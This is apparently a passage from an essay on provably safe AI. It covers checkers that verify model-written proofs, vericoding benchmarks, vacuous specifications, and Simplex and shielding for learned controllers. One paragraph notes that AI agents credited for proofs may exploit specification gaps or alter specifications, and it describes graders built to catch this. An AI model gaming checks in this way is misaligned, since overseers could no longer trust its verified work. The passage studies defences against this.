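The guarantee and the capability can come from different parts of a system. A large learned model can propose a proof, a program or an action, and a small deterministic program can check the proposal before anyone relies on it. Checking a proposal is often far easier than finding one, so people can verify the checker and don't have to trust the model, which may be random, opaque or hostile.

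This arrangement does not fit neatly into either of Yampolskiy's two categories. The whole system can be non-deterministic, because the model may propose something different each time, but the part that provides the guarantee is deterministic and rule-based. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks the randomness of language models suits them to this work, because they can keep suggesting new candidates and a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

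The loss in capability depends on how many good proposals the checker rejects. Lean's kernel rejects almost no valuable mathematics, since it accepts any proof written out in full, however original. A chess program restricted to legal moves loses nothing. For other tasks, the checker may reject much of what the model could have done well.

### Turning what a network knows into verified code

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes applying this division of work to AI in general. People would use their most powerful networks to discover new algorithms and knowledge rather than deploy them directly. AI would then turn these discoveries into ordinary programs with proofs, a process he calls *vericoding*. A person writes the specification, the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker, which Tegmark says could be as short as 300 lines of Python, examines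 the proof. He points out that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to steer a rocket, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

This would also remove much of the difficulty of verifying large networks, because nobody would have to prove anything about the network that made the discovery. But the proposal works only for knowledge that a network can write down. Tegmark notes that cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can write down a modest share. He conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, so a near-superintelligent system could write down much of what it knows. FunSearch's short program for building sets of points is a small example that supports the conjecture, but nobody has tested it for skills such as recognising a rash, where even the specification would be hard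 to write.

Until recently, the proofs were the main obstacle. Donaldson reports that the proof for the seL4 kernel was around 165,000 lines long, about 19 times the length of the kernel's code. When one feature was added later, updating the proof took one person about a year. He had worked on formal verification for twelve years before leaving it for random testing, which could handle far larger programs. The models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5, convinced him that verification might now scale. He had never used Lean, but with the model's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof about what randomly generated data can contain.

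Benchmark results show the same advance. DafnyBench contains 782 programs with specifications, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The AI must supply the missing hints that the verifier needs to complete each proof. Tegmark says success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts programs solved by at least one of several models, and that the best single model solved about 89%.

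Vericoding proper, where the AI also writes the program, was harder. Tegmark gives success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. Without reasoning or tools, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them in up to five attempts, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts after reading the error messages, it solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with 50. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model work with the checker over many rounds, as a human programmer would.

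In October 2026, AI completed a benchmark of this kind, VeriContest, which consists of 1,007 programming-competition problems in Rust, each with a program and a specification. In its designers' tests, GPT-5.5 had proved only 13.95% of the programs correct on a single attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean and gave the resulting 1,325 theorems to Claude Opus 5.5, which proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The typical proof took just over three minutes.

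One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number, returning 0 if the result is too large for a 32-bit format. The program moves one digit at a time from the remaining number to the result, so starting from 123 it goes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus found an invariant for this loop, which is that finishing the loop from any pair the program reaches gives the same correct answer. Opus turned this into a full proof in about two minutes, using three official checks, and had never seen the benchmark's own proof.

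The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the improvement in the models. Opus could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt in a different verification system. But when Serbanuta and colleagues tried Opus in that system on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one. The Lean proofs also depend on accurate translations. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the translated specifications. An AI agent reviewed the rest, checking some groups only by sampling, and found no errors.

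Larger programs remain harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications in total, covering areas such as cryptography and distributed systems. The best agent wrote and fully proved the code for 27 projects but proved none of the specifications for the hardest ones. The agents did worst on properties that depend on several parts of a project working together, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building the shared set of intermediate results they needed. These figures are from August, and newer models might do better.

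Ye and colleagues also observed that agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. This is harmless if the simpler algorithm is as good, but it can reduce capability. The simpler algorithm might be much slower, for example, and checking it against a specification that covers only the output wouldn't reveal this.

### When the proof is right and the program is useless

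AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs more quickly than it has made specifications reliable. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain-language description 92% of the time, but a correct specification only 48% of the time. When it had to write the specification, the program and the proof, it succeeded on about 5% of problems. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker can't make up for this because it can't detect that the specification is wrong.

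*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines verified code whose specification requires too little. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for sorting but much harder to notice for a medical-records system.

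An AI that gets credit for completed proofs has an incentive to find such gaps. The graders in Vero therefore reject proofs that introduce new axioms. They also copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project to ensure that it hasn't altered the specifications. Specifications and reference programs can also contain honest mistakes. Ye and colleagues let anyone submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program was wrong, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Because this technique catches contradictions, it doesn't detect specifications that merely require too little.

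### Networks that an AI writes by hand

A verified program can also be a neural network. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model had chosen from a written specification, without any training on data. They tried to prove that each network was correct on every permitted input, and succeeded for 12 of 15. One of the 12 computes the checksum of a bank card number and correctly accepts or rejects each of the 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers. The proof takes a tenth of a second because many numbers lead to the same internal totals, so a program can check them together.

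The proofs also hold for the networks as they run, whatever the order of additions. For nearly all the networks, this is because the additions are exact, as in fixed-point arithmetic. Every value is a whole number of small units, and no total exceeds 2²⁴ units, the limit up to which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number exactly.

One of the 12 networks, which works out the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, needed a correction first. The language model had given one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day out. In a further test with 30 new specifications, Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt was provably exact for 25. The other five calculated income tax under invented rules and came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar.

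These networks show that a neural network can be fully verifiable when people know exactly what it should compute. But a short program could do most of the same jobs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the program is simpler for a standalone rule. The networks also fail without warning on inputs the proof doesn't cover. One that finds the shortest route between two points is exact for distances up to 4,096 but reports every longer distance as 4,096. The proof identifies this limit in advance, so a programmer can add a warning. Nobody could do the same for a network whose correct behaviour in unfamiliar cases is unknown.

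### A second controller that can stop the first

Machines that act in the world can't always wait for a proof that each action is safe, so engineers can give a capable but unproven controller a simple backup. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a monitor switches from the main controller to a verified backup before the machine leaves the states from which the backup can keep it safe. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example, because its backup flight controller used the well-tried control laws of the older 747. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

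Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup is a short program that brakes. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 400/10 = 40 m. The monitor can't wait until the gap is 40 m, because the car keeps moving until the monitor's next check and while the brakes take effect. If this takes half a second in total, the car covers another 10 m, so the handover has to come when the gap is 50 m:

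gap needed = v × t + v²/(2a),

where t is the reaction time.

Even 50 m is too little if the learned controller might be accelerating. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 10.4 m in that half-second and reach 21.5 m/s. It would then need another 46.2 m to stop, so the monitor should hand over at about 57 m. With this margin, the car can always stop in time whatever the learned controller does, provided that the brakes, the sensors and the half-second are as the engineers assumed. The water tank's safety valve worked the same way.

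On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop instead of 40. If the monitor can't detect whether the road is wet, the guarantee requires it to brake 40 m earlier than necessary on every dry day. At a steady 10 m/s the margin falls to only 5 + 10 = 15 m, so a car with the guarantee can still drive down a crowded street, but not as fast as a skilled driver willing to take a small risk.

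### Removing the unsafe choices

*Shielding* interferes less because a shield only removes unsafe actions from the learned controller's options, rather than taking over. Suppose the car is 52 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, its controls now respond immediately, and the learned controller chooses one of three actions every half-second. The shield calculates where each action would lead and allows it only if the car could still stop before the obstacle afterwards.

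| Action for the next half-second | Gap afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 41.6 m | 21.5 m/s | 46.2 m | No |
| Keep the same speed | 42.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | Yes |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 42.6 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | Yes |

The invariant is that the gap is never smaller than the stopping distance. Braking always preserves it, because each metre the car travels while braking shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action, which is braking. If the learned controller picks its actions at random, the shield sets the probability of unsafe ones to zero, just as a sampler can block a token, and the guarantee holds on every run.

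A perfect shield would take away only the ability to do unsafe things. Real shields also block some safe actions, because they have to allow for the worst case in their world model. On a two-lane road, cars pass each other a couple of metres apart at a combined speed of perhaps 40 m/s. If the model allowed for an oncoming driver swerving across at the last moment, no action would count as safe and the car could never use the road. Engineers have to assume that other drivers mostly keep to their lanes, and the guarantee fails when one doesn't.

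A monitor or shield also depends on accurate information about what is in front of the car. If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images and fails to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, the braking program never starts, even though every line of it is verified. Zheng and colleagues warn that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty in open-ended surroundings. They suggest that the perception system should report "unknown" when its estimate is uncertain. The car could then slow down, which is safer but reduces performance further.

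### Where nobody can write the checker

The car example works because engineers know what a crash is, how brakes behave and that a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft can't make itself safe by stopping, so its backup has to be able to fly and land it. A surgical robot can't simply let go in the middle of an operation. When a safe state is harder to reach, the backup has to be more capable, which makes it harder to verify.

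In a novel domain, people may not know which states are safe. Suppose an AI designs and runs a chemical process that nobody has tried before. Engineers can't specify safe temperatures if they don't know when the mixture might explode. Switching everything off may not be safe either, because some reactions run out of control when the cooling stops. The engineers could keep the process within the small range of conditions they already understand and widen it as they learn more. The AI then couldn't use any method that required going outside that range, even if it had correctly worked out that the method was safe.

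Here Yampolskiy's trade-off is real, and it affects the abilities that would make a superintelligence useful. But the trade-off depends on what people can specify in advance, and novelty doesn't always make specifying harder. In mathematics, Lean can check an argument unlike any before it because the rules of proof stay the same for every theorem, while a chemical plant or an economy has no such fixed set of rules.

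A capable AI could also propose the world model, the specification and the backup controller. Software could check the proof that connects them, and experiments could test parts of the model. People would still have to judge whether the specification ruled out every harm they cared about, in a domain the AI understood better than they did.
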